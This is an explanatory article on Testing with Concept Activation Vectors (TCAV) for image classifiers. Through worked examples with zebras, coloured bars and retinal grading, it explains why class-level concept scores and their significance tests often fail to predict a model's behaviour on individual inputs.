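# Whether a concept explanation that shows a model responds to a concept predicts its behaviour on individual inputs

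## Concept explanations, class-level scores and single predictions

A concept explanation describes how an AI model's outputs depend on a property that people can name, such as stripes in a photograph or food quality in a restaurant review. Researchers want these explanations because people can make little sense of the pixel values and long lists of internal numbers that a model works with. One of the most widely used techniques is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, mostly for image classifiers.

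Suppose an analyst applies a concept explanation method to an image classifier and reports that its "zebra" output responds to stripes. Someone else has a single photograph of an animal in tall grass and wants to know what the classifier will do with it. The analyst's finding is about zebra photographs as a class. Whether it helps with this photograph depends on how the analyst arrived at it and on what the second person wants to predict.

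### From a photograph to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as zebra, horse or fire engine. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process an input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights fixed by training, and passes the resulting numbers to the next layer. These resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input.

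The last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest logit. If a photograph gets 7 for zebra, 5 for horse and less for every other class, the output is "zebra".

Many classifiers also convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the same gain in a logit can change the probability a lot or very little, depending on the input's original logits. Suppose the only two classes are zebra and horse. If the two logits start out equal, raising the zebra logit by one point raises the zebra probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If the zebra logit is already four points ahead, the same increase raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993.

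### How example pictures become a direction

No part of a network is labelled "striped", so in TCAV the analyst has to define the concept with a set of examples. To test for curliness, the analyst collects pictures of curly hairstyles and curly textures. The concept does not have to be one of the classifier's classes, and the pictures do not have to come from its training data. For some of their tests, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

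The drawback of this freedom is that the concept is whatever the pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the people in the CEO pictures wore suits.

To represent the concept as a vector, the analyst runs the concept pictures and a set of random pictures through the network and records their activations at one chosen layer. Each picture is then a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary with most of the concept pictures on one side and most of the random pictures on the other. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures.

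The boundary also depends on which random pictures are used. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Two analysts who use the same pictures of stripes but different random pictures can get somewhat different "stripes" directions.

The analyst moves the photograph's activations a very small step along the CAV, runs the remaining layers, and measures how fast the zebra logit changes. That rate is the concept sensitivity. Its sign shows whether a little more of the concept, as the CAV represents it, would raise the zebra logit for this photograph (positive) or lower it (negative).

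TCAV first calculates the model's sensitivity to a concept on single inputs. To get a result for a class such as "zebra", the analyst repeats the calculation for every input with that label and reports the fraction with a positive sensitivity. This fraction is the TCAV score. *Detecting Concepts*, Li's introductory chapter on the method, gives the example of a score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras, meaning that the concept pushes the model towards "zebra" on 80% of the zebra images.

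### Explaining a class and explaining an input

A class-level (or global) explanation is one statement about a whole class or dataset. An input-level (or local) explanation is about the model's output on one input. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) give the example of a doctor, who may ask why a model gives this patient a certain diagnosis, or why it gives that diagnosis to a certain group of patients in general.

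Kim and colleagues saw the class-level form as an advantage. Someone who has only explanations of single pictures must go through them one at a time to reach any general conclusion, and may find that the explanations for two pictures of the same class contradict each other, which damages trust. That worry is fair, but contradictory explanations can also be accurate. The network may depend heavily on the stripes in one photograph of a zebra and on the outline of the head and mane in another, a difference that a single score for the class leaves out.

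It is not fully settled how far a class-level explanation applies to individual members of the class. Kim and colleagues define a global explanation as one that is "true for most data points in a class", which allows for exceptions. They also write that TCAV's explanations hold for each class and "not only" for a single data point, which could be misread as a claim about every data point in the class. Later writers have been more careful. Li says that TCAV relates a concept to a class and does not explain a single prediction. *Less is More* (2024) says more generally that class-level concept methods describe what characterises a class and do not usually explain specific images.

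In a simple kind of model, a concept's importance to a class can differ from its contribution to a single prediction. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider classifiers that compute a value for each concept in an image and then add up these values, each multiplied by a weight. The weight that links "horn" to "rhinoceros" is the same for all images, and it measures the concept's class-level importance. The horn's contribution to one image's rhinoceros score is this weight multiplied by the image's horn value. If a tree hides the animal's head and the horn value is zero, the contribution is zero, however large the weight.

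### Encoded and used

A claim that a model "has" a concept can mean that the model encodes the concept, so that an observer can read it off the activations, or that the model uses it, so that the output depends on it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) matches a TCAV measurement to each meaning. The accuracy of the linear classifier behind the CAV shows whether the network encodes the concept, and concept sensitivity shows whether the prediction uses it.

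The fact that a model encodes a concept is weak evidence that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the models were trained only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover the tense of new sentences from the models' activations, where guessing would score 50%. For one type of model, the probe reached 82.8% when the model had been trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from word representations learned earlier from other text. When the researchers started a model of this type from random word representations, the probe's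 accuracy fell to about 61%.

A model can also use activations from which a probe recovers the concept poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts black shapes on an empty background. To test whether the model used the activations at one shape's position, they copied them from a run on a two-shape image into a run on a one-shape image and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the middle layers it did, even though a probe recovered the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers a probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect on the answer. This is one small model on an artificial task, checked on 20 pairs of images, but it is enough to show that a probe's accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to use the information.

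A model can also use a concept to a greater or lesser degree, which affects how well the concept predicts single answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small language model, and split the activations into thousands of separate components. Of the 100 components that the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting 16 components that were important to both the probe and the model's answer reversed the answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 reversed it on 27%. Deleting an equal number of components that only the probe relied on reversed about 6%, and deleting random ones reversed 1%. The model therefore uses the shared components, but even the larger deletion left its answer unchanged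 on nearly three quarters of the statements.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more reserved than the α-TCAV paper about whether concept sensitivity shows that a model uses a concept. They think CAVs and similar read-outs do not in general provide causal evidence about a concept's role. They give more weight to studies that also intervene, for instance by pushing the activations along the concept direction or by deleting the components associated with it. Concept sensitivity falls somewhere between a read-out and an intervention. It accurately describes how the layers above the chosen one would respond to a tiny step along the concept direction. But an analyst fitted that direction, and two photographs that differ only in their stripes may have activations that differ along another one.

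### Three things one might want to predict

The person with the photograph could be after any of three things.

- The direction of response is whether more of the concept would raise or lower the model's score for this input. Would bolder stripes on the animal in the grass raise its zebra logit?
- The size of response is how much the model's output on this input would change if the concept changed by a stated amount. If someone painted out all the stripes, by how many points would the zebra logit fall?
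- The output is simply what the model returns. Will the classifier call this animal a zebra?

A class-level score comes closest to predicting the direction of a concept's effect on a single input. If the TCAV score for stripes in the zebra class is 0.8, guessing that more stripes would raise the zebra logit will be right for 80% of the photographs in the analyst's set, because the score is the proportion of photographs for which this holds. The score doesn't show which photographs make up the other 20%.

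Concept sensitivity shows the direction in which a prediction changes but not how much it changes, because it is a slope at one point. Schrouff and colleagues note that a high sensitivity is compatible with a very small rise in the prediction, from 0.9 to 0.92, and with a very large one, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Knowing the size of a model's response to a concept is not enough to predict its output either, as an invented example with four zebra photographs shows. For simplicity, the horse logit is 5 for every photograph, with or without stripes.

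| Photograph | Zebra logit | Zebra logit, stripes removed | Output | Output, stripes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view in sunlight | 12 | 9 | zebra | zebra |
| In tall grass | 7 | 4 | zebra | horse |
| Close-up of the head | 7 | 6.5 | zebra | zebra |
| In fog | 4 | 1 | horse | horse |

Stripes raise the zebra logit in all four images, so a guess about the direction of the effect would be correct each time. The rise is three points for the side view, the animal in the grass and the animal in the fog, but it decides the output only for the animal in the grass. In the sunlit side view, the zebra logit leads by more than three points, so the classifier would answer "zebra" without the stripes. In the fog, it answers "horse" even with them. The close-up starts from the same scores as the animal in the grass, but stripes barely raise its zebra logit.

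A person can correctly guess a model's output without understanding the concept's role. If a classifier is right on 95 of every 100 zebra photographs, "zebra" is a good guess for the next one, even from someone who has never heard of concept sensitivity. This complicates any experiment that judges an explanation by how well people predict outputs after reading it.

### Average and individual effects

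A medical treatment can help patients on average and still harm some of them. Doctors treat many strokes with tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. According to *Can we bust the fear of symptomatic intracerebral hemorrhage due to tPA?*, an opinion article, 32 of every 100 patients with this kind of stroke benefit from the drug and 3 are harmed by bleeding in the brain. The average effect, which is the mean change across all the patients, is favourable and a sound reason to offer the treatment, but the individual effect, which is the change in one patient, is harmful for those 3.

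An average can hide the responses of many individuals, not just a few exceptions. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes the extreme case of two equally large groups of patients with exactly opposite responses to a treatment. The average effect then tends towards zero, however large the trial and however good its data, even though the treatment makes a real difference to every patient.

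The same reasoning applies to a concept and a classifier, except that a TCAV score is the share of inputs with a positive response to the concept, not the average response. Suppose a small increase in stripes raises the zebra logit by 0.1 on 80 photographs and lowers it by 1 on the other 20. The share of positive responses is 0.8, but the mean response is −0.12. An analyst who relied on the share would give a photograph's owner the opposite advice from one who relied on the mean. The first would be wrong about 20 of the photographs and the second about 80.

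The owner has one advantage over a doctor. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* explains that no one can observe a drug's true effect in a single patient, because that would take two outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and each patient supplies only one. A classifier can process the same photograph twice, once with the stripes and once without, and the difference between the two results is the individual effect. The difficulty is producing the second photograph, a counterfactual in which the stripes are gone but the animal's shape, the grass and the light stay the same.

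## Stripes and zebras: what a class-level score contains and leaves out

TCAV computes its class-level score from measurements on single photographs, so we can follow the calculation step by step to see which facts about a photograph remain in the final score.

### From one slope to a share

To measure concept sensitivity, the analyst cuts the network in two at the chosen layer. The lower part, f, turns a photograph x into activations. The upper part, h, turns those activations into the logit of one class, such as zebra. With v for the CAV, scaled to length one, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity as

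S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) gives the rate at which the logit rises or falls with each activation. The dot product multiplies each rate by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the results. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). A photograph with gradient (3, 1) has a sensitivity of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Another with gradient (1, −3) has a sensitivity of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a little more of the concept would lower its zebra logit. As Li explains, the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and negative when it is larger.

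Two photographs of the same class can have different gradients because the upper part of a network is usually not linear. A unit that passes information on for one photograph may be inactive for another. TCAV deals with this by approximating the upper part with a separate linear function around each input (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*), so the method is local up to this stage.

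With X for the set of all inputs with the label "zebra", the formula for the class-level score is

TCAV score = (number of x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X)

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could also take size into account, but they prefer the share because it is easy to read for a whole label. Schrouff and colleagues ignore size because nobody knows in advance what scale the sensitivities will have. A value of 0.3 could be large in one layer and negligible in another.

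Kim and colleagues recalculate each score with fresh sets of random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In many experiments they also use a relative CAV, where the linear classifier separates pictures of stripes from pictures of other textures, such as dots and meshes, instead of random pictures. A high score then means that moving the activations towards stripes and away from the other textures would raise the zebra logit.

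### The findings of 2018

In a 2018 conference paper, Kim and colleagues first applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers then widely used. Some results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and the Siberian husky for dogsleds. At one layer, dots also scored highly for zebras, but this result failed the significance test. In all the remaining tests, stripes were the most important texture.

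Other results pointed to biases in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one ethnic group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". For "dumbbell", arms mattered more than the other concepts tested, presumably because many training pictures show someone holding one. Mucsányi and colleagues notice that both red and green have high scores for fire engines, and take this as a sign that the training pictures come mainly from countries with red or green fire engines.

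These are audits of a model, so a class-level result is appropriate. Someone who learns that a classifier associates aprons with women has a reason to look at the training data, regardless of how the classifier handles any particular image of an apron.

A more recent run gives an idea of the numbers. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library that explains neural networks, applies the method to GoogLeNet with 50 zebra photographs and 120 pictures of stripes. It compares the stripes with two sets of random pictures at three layers, which gives six scores. Four of them are 1.00 and the other two are 0.98, meaning that 49 of the 50 photographs had a positive value. (The tutorial averages slopes along a path instead of taking the slope at one point, but it counts signs in the same way.)

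The tutorial also prints a figure for the size of the sensitivities, which varies far more than the score. At one layer it is 2.20 with the first set of random pictures and 1.08 with the second, but the score is 1.00 both times, so the scores alone don't show the difference. Some of that difference may come from the CAV rather than the network, because the library uses the linear classifier's raw weights as the CAV, and their overall length can change from run to run.

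### Captions and tags

To check the scores against something known, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures whose useful information they could control. They wrote a caption into each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced a fixed proportion of the captions with random words, so at a noise level of 0.3 a picture had a 30% chance of a misleading caption. They used a different noise level for each network.

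A network trained this way can rely on the object, the caption or both. Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it used. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object. They then calculated TCAV scores for the object and caption concepts and compared them with these accuracies.

For cabs, all four networks did well without captions and had high scores for the object. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, as expected when captions become less useful, and so did the score for the object. Kim and colleagues conclude that the score closely matches the approximate ground truth.

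The ground truth in this experiment is also measured by class. Each network has one accuracy for cabs and one for cucumbers, so the comparison rests on eight pairs of numbers. The score tends to be higher for networks that classify more of a class correctly without captions. The experiment was not designed to show which cucumber images a network would get wrong.

A later version of the experiment was less favourable to TCAV. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) used the same three classes but tagged the pictures with a letter in a coloured square, "Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers. They trained five networks, on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures were tagged. They then tested the networks on 200 pictures of each class with a wrong tag. This was harsher than the earlier test, which removed the tags, because a wrong tag would lead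 a network that relied on tags to a wrong answer.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis because of their "T". The TCAV scores hardly tracked this drop in accuracy. For the network trained without tags, they were high for the objects and neutral or negative for the tags, as expected. For the other networks, they were high for both the objects and the tags, even where accuracy had fallen far.

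De Santis and colleagues were promoting a rival method that measures size, so they had an interest in this outcome, but their explanation follows from the formula. If a network uses both the cucumber and the tag, more of either will raise the logit of the class it indicates, and both scores can be close to 1. When the cucumber and the tag point to different classes, the output depends on which has the larger effect, and this can't be determined from the signs.

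### Grading eyes

In its medical application, the 2018 paper examines a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). Doctors assign these levels by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from earlier laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

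For level 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. The model departed from medical practice for level 1, the mild form, where HMA, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, had a relatively high score. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The medical expert who worked with Kim and colleagues said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

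The high score is consistent with the frequent error but does not explain it. By the formula, a high HMA score for level 1 means that more HMA would raise the level 1 logit in most level 1 eyes, which by itself makes the correct grade more likely. The model grades an eye as level 2 only if the level 2 logit is higher than the level 1 logit, and a score for level 1 does not measure the level 2 logit. The expert learned something useful about the model, but she could not have used the score to identify which patients' eyes it would misgrade.

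### "True for each class"

When Kim and colleagues argued for a class-level measure, a popular alternative was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most for the classification of one picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the two maps do not show how important ears are to the class "cat", and adding a third map would not show it either.

They also asked fifty people recruited online to look at saliency maps from the caption networks, four pictures at a time, and rate how important the object and the caption were to the model. Participants correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against using those maps to draw conclusions about a model as a whole. It is weaker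 evidence for TCAV, since nobody in the experiment saw TCAV scores. Participants also judged what the model relied on rather than predicting what it would do with a new picture.

The formula also means that the claim that TCAV's explanations hold for each class and "not only" for a single data point should be read as a claim about the class as a whole. A share describes a set, as an average age describes the pupils in a school, and it tells us about every photograph in the set only if it is exactly 0 or 1. On the web page for their software, Kim and colleagues use a looser phrase, "generally true for a class of interest", which is closer to what the formula gives.

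The score does support a guess about the direction of response on an individual input. Schnoor and colleagues rewrite it as the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class has a positive sensitivity. If the score is 0.1, the better guess is "not positive", which will be right 90% of the time. A score of 0.5 doesn't help, because either guess will be right half the time.

This prediction applies only to the same network, layer and CAV, and to photographs of the same kind as those in the analyst's set. It is also less precise when the set is small. With 50 photographs and a score of 0.8, the true share could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower because of sampling error alone. The choice of random pictures adds further instability.

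The photograph must also belong to the class. The analyst selects the photographs by their labels, so the 80% applies to pictures of zebras, including those that the network classifies as something else. The owner of the photograph from the tall grass may not know what animal it shows, and so may not know whether the score applies to it.

Scores near 0.5 are the easiest to misread. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes such a score as a sign of "no consistent effect", but the concept may still affect every photograph in the class. If it strongly raises the logit in half of them and strongly lowers it in the other half, the score is 0.5, and the concept would fail the significance test in the 2018 paper, which looks for scores that differ from 0.5.

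### A perfect score that leaves the outputs open

The most favourable case for a class-level score is one in which every input responds to the concept in exactly the same way. This case is common in practice. In many image classifiers, including the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, one of the last layers averages the activations over the whole picture, and after that there is only a single linear step. For activations a, the zebra logit is

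w · a + b

where w is a list of weights and b, the bias, is a constant that the network adds for this class. The gradient of this expression is w, whatever the photograph. The sensitivity is therefore w · v for every input.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the score is then exactly 1 or exactly 0, because all the sensitivities are the same number, so either all of them are positive or none is. The score does not depend on the photographs, so there is no need to run them through the network. It does not depend on the bias either, because a constant has zero slope.

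Their own measurements show how such a score can look more impressive than it is. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in a dataset of celebrity photographs in which more than 99% of the blond people wear no necktie. At the averaging layer, the score of "necktie" for the non-blond class was 1.000 in all three networks, with no variation between runs. Each run yields a single sign, which the formula counts once for every photograph, so a reader could mistake the score for overwhelming evidence from many photographs.

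A small example shows how much this perfect score leaves undetermined. The CAV is again (0.8, 0.6) and w is (3, 1), so the sensitivity is 3 for every photograph. The horse logit is always 5, as in the earlier example with four zebras. The table shows three zebra photographs before and after the analyst adds one unit of the stripes direction to their activations, for two networks that differ only in the bias.

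| Photograph | Activations | Bias 0: before | Bias 0: stripes added | Bias −6: before | Bias −6: stripes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the camera | (3, 1) | 10, zebra | 13, zebra | 4, horse | 7, zebra |
| Half hidden | (1, 1) | 4, horse | 7, zebra | −2, horse | 1, horse |
| At dusk | (0, 1) | 1, horse | 4, horse | −5, horse | −2, horse |

In the network with a bias of 0, the added stripes raise all three logits by 3 points but change only the decision about the half-hidden animal. The other photographs were too far from the decision boundary, where the zebra and horse logits are equal, for 3 points to move them across it.

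In the network with a bias of −6, the same 3 points change the decision only for the animal close to the camera. Without added stripes, this network classifies all three zebras as horses. With a bias of 5, the network would produce logits of 15, 9 and 6 and classify all three correctly. The share of correct answers can therefore range from none to all while the TCAV score stays at 1.

The score leaves out the starting distance between the zebra logit and the horse logit, and a slope contains no information about that distance. This is not a weakness in the score as an estimate. In this example, the class-level statement holds for every photograph, and the direction of response is certain. The size of the response is also the same for every photograph, although the score does not show it, since the score would also be 1 if the sensitivity were 0.003.

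At earlier layers, the part of the network above them is not linear, so the sensitivities vary and the score can take values between 0 and 1. Aslam and colleagues compared the scores at these layers with those at the averaging layer. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the averaging layer, but there were large exceptions. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, agreement fell to 0.24 at the fifth layer back with one way of calculating the CAV. The linear case is therefore often a fair guide to the last few layers but a poor one to earlier layers. The argument about the starting point does not depend on linearity, because adding a constant to a logit leaves its slope unchanged in any network.

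### Nine small slopes and one large one

When the sensitivities vary, their mean can have the opposite sign from most of them, as in the earlier example of 100 photographs. For a more extreme example, suppose that nine of ten zebra photographs have a sensitivity of +0.01 and the tenth has a sensitivity of −5. The score is 0.9, even though the positive sensitivities are tiny and the mean is (9 × 0.01 − 5) / 10, or about −0.49.

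The guess "positive" will be right for nine of the ten photographs, but stripes barely affect the logit in those nine. If the analyst moves the activations a tenth of a unit along the CAV, the logit rises by about 0.001 in each of them, which would hardly ever change a decision. In the tenth photograph, where the guess is wrong, the same move lowers the logit by about 0.5.

If the sizes are swapped, so that nine photographs have a sensitivity of +5 and one has −0.01, the score is still 0.9, although stripes now strongly favour "zebra" in nine of the ten photographs. De Santis and colleagues similarly point out that grass and dimples might have identical TCAV scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

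A second number, the magnitude score, would separate such cases. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of the library behind the zebra tutorial, defines it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. (The tutorial's size figure can exceed 1, so it must follow a different formula.) The magnitude score is 0.09 / 5.09, or about 0.02, for the first set of ten photographs and above 0.999 for the second. An analyst who reported both numbers would at least alert readers to the difference, though readers still would not know which photograph was the exception.

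The nine small values are also so close to zero that a slightly different CAV, computed with a different set of random pictures, could make all nine negative. The score would then drop from 0.9 to 0, although the network was the same and the sensitivities had barely changed.

### Absent stripes, other concepts and other animals

Sensitivity to stripes measures how the output would change if the activations moved towards the concept. It can be calculated for a zebra in thick fog as well as for one in sunlight, and in the linear case the two values are the same. A high score for stripes is therefore compatible with a photograph in which no stripes are visible and so cannot have contributed to the output.

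De Santis and colleagues averaged the contributions of concepts over a class. If a concept appeared in only some of the pictures, they averaged over just those pictures. For the class "church", they used only interiors to measure the importance of pews and only exteriors for steeples. Otherwise the results would have depended on what share of the pictures were interiors. The TCAV score, by contrast, counts every picture with the label.

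The output also depends on concepts that the analyst has not tested. De Santis and colleagues trained one network with a tag on every picture, using "Z" for zebras. The network classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". An analyst who tested only the "Z" tag would have missed this rule.

Finally, the score covers only inputs with the label in question, but the network can output "zebra" for any input. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues altered two kinds of image to make the network classify them as zebras. One was essentially random noise (for which they report a figure of 100%), and the other was a photograph of something else with changes too small to see (99%). The network classified both as zebras, but the distribution of TCAV scores for stripes was different from the one for real zebras. They suggest that such a difference could help detect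 manipulated images. The difference also means that the network can output "zebra" without its usual response to stripes.

The opposite can happen without any manipulation. De Santis and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a standard network classified as a dalmatian. By their measure, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The network responded to spots much as it does in photographs of dalmatians. A TCAV score for spots in the dalmatian class uses only photographs of dalmatians, so it would have been the same whether or not the network made this mistake.

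## Coloured bars: a significant score for a concept the model does not use

A TCAV score can be true of a class and still be of little help with a single photograph. For zebras, it is hard to check whether the score is true even of the class, because nobody knows exactly how much a photograph classifier relies on stripes. Schrouff and colleagues therefore tested TCAV on a network simple enough for them to know what it relied on.

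### A network that ignores colour

Schrouff and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. Each image shows a red or green bar on a noisy black background, and a vertical bar is as likely to be red as a horizontal one. The network classified every test image correctly.

Researchers can recolour a drawn bar without changing anything else in the image, which is harder to do with a zebra. Schrouff and colleagues gave the network each test image in both colours. Changing the colour shifted the network's output, the probability that the bar is vertical, by 0.0011 on average. A shift of that size can change the decision only if the probability was already almost exactly 0.5, so for practical purposes the network ignores colour.

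The model still encodes colour. A CAV pointing from red to green separated new red and green bars perfectly at all three layers. Unused concepts are not always this easy to separate. When Schrouff and colleagues trained another network to report the colour of the bars, a CAV for orientation scored only between 51 and 59, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing.

In the orientation network, the sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but their signs were consistent within each layer. More green would raise the "vertical" output according to the first two layers and lower it according to the third. Colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers. An analyst with only these results would report that the network uses colour to judge orientation.

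The results would also mislead someone who wanted to predict whether making one bar greener would raise or lower the output. They would guess that it raises the output from the results at two layers, and that it lowers the output from the results at another, although the network and the image are the same. In fact, repainting the bar hardly changes the output.

### How an unused concept gets a perfect score

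A made-up network shows how this can happen. Let the logit for "vertical" be

10 × o + 0.01 × c

where o is +1 for a vertical bar and −1 for a horizontal one, and c is +1 for green and −1 for red. The sensitivity to colour is 0.01 for every image, so the TCAV score for colour is 1, the same as for orientation. Repainting a red bar green raises the logit by 0.02, but the logit is about 10 points away from the decision boundary. Training has little reason to remove the 0.01, because the network already gives the right answer every time.

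Colour can get a perfect score even if its weight is exactly zero. The analyst fits the CAV to a limited number of example images, and in one sample the green bars may be vertical slightly more often than the red ones. The CAV for colour then leans a little towards "vertical". If its component in that direction is 0.01, the sensitivity is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for every image and the score is 1. Another sample might make the CAV lean the other way, and the score would be 0.

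Schrouff and colleagues saw this kind of flipping. They expected an unused concept to score about 0.5, but the scores were typically 0 or 1 and switched between the two when they refitted the CAV on resampled examples. To measure this, they took a concept's score in a network that uses it and subtracted its score in a network that does not. The difference should be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For colour at the middle layer, both ends of the 95% interval were 0, so colour scored as high in the network that ignores it as in the network trained to report it. At the other two layers, the interval ran from 0 to 1.

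The bars are an artificial case, but larger networks gave similar results. Schrouff and colleagues trained some of these networks to recognise objects pasted onto photographs of scenes, and others to recognise the scenes. At the last layer of one type of network, the interval covered all or nearly all of the range from 0 to 1 for five of the six concepts.

This matters for audits, which seemed to be the best use of TCAV. For the class "basketball" in a standard image classifier, Schrouff and colleagues found TCAV scores of 0.85 for the perceived gender of the players and 0.91 for their perceived race. When they measured how much each concept contributed to the predictions, they could not distinguish either contribution from chance. The two high scores are therefore weak evidence of bias, though Schrouff and colleagues warn that this result does not prove the classifier unbiased.

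### What the significance test asks

Kim and colleagues introduced their significance test because any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a random one. The analyst uses a t-test to judge how far the mean score over n runs, each with fresh random pictures, lies from 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores. The concept passes if t is far enough from zero in either direction. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when an analyst tests several hypotheses.

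With 500 runs the denominator becomes very small. If the mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.2, t is about 5.6, well above the threshold of roughly 2.2. The test can therefore detect a small but consistent departure from 0.5, and more runs make it easier to pass. It does not measure whether the concept changes any output. In the made-up network above, the scores for colour would all be 1, and extra runs would not reveal that colour has no effect on the output.

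The 500 runs are also less independent than they look, because they all use the same concept pictures. If most of the green examples happen to be vertical, every run has the same bias towards vertical bars.

After consulting Kim and colleagues, Schrouff and colleagues report that the published software compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs, not with the fixed value of 0.5 used in the paper. This seems fairer, but it works poorly near the output, where the rest of the network is almost linear and nearly every direction gets a score of 0 or 1.

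Suppose 10 of 20 random CAVs score 1 and the other 10 score 0, while a concept scores 1 in all of its 20 runs. The means, 0.5 and 1, are more than four standard errors apart, so the concept is significant under the t-test. Yet half of the random CAVs also score 1, and the rest are just as extreme in the opposite direction.

A permutation test avoids this error. The analyst shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the example pictures, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, records its score, and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the score from the original labels. In the example, every score from shuffled labels is 0 or 1, as far from 0.5 as possible, so the p-value is 1 and the concept fails the test.

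If the rest of the network is exactly linear, every concept fails this strict test for the same reason, however important it is. The test can therefore identify important concepts only at layers where meaningless directions produce a range of scores.

### Aprons and sharks

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested how often TCAV finds an effect where there should be none. They chose concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, pairing colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark", and tested five layers of GoogLeNet. They counted any significant result as a false positive.

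TCAV with its t-test had a false positive rate of 100% for both classes, with or without a correction for multiple tests. Pfau and colleagues compared it with their own method, RCAV, which takes a step of fixed length along the CAV, records the change in the class probability, and uses a permutation test. Before correction, RCAV's false positive rate was 5% for the colours and 13% for the textures, which would fit one false positive in 20 results and two in 15. After correction, it was 0% for both.

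The permutation test accounted for only part of this improvement. Pfau and colleagues tried both methods with three different tests for the shark and the textures, and found the following false positive rates before correction.

| Significance test | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

With the t-test, RCAV did almost as badly as TCAV. But an analyst who kept TCAV's sensitivities and changed only the test would still have got 60% here before correction.

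Some of the results called "false" in this experiment may be real effects, because Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs by intuition and acknowledge that they have no ground truth for them. A classifier could well respond to colour in aprons, since many are a single plain colour. It could also treat stripes as evidence against a shark, and both tests count such negative effects as significant. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, where the truth is known, but CAVs are often less accurate there, so the result might not carry over to trained networks.

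Some of the 100% may therefore be real responses. Even so, a t-test that every concept passes at every layer gives an analyst no information. When Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the original TCAV experiments, every result was again significant.

### Directions that settle and scores that do not

The CAV varies with the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau show in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that using more examples stabilises the CAV but does not always stabilise the score.

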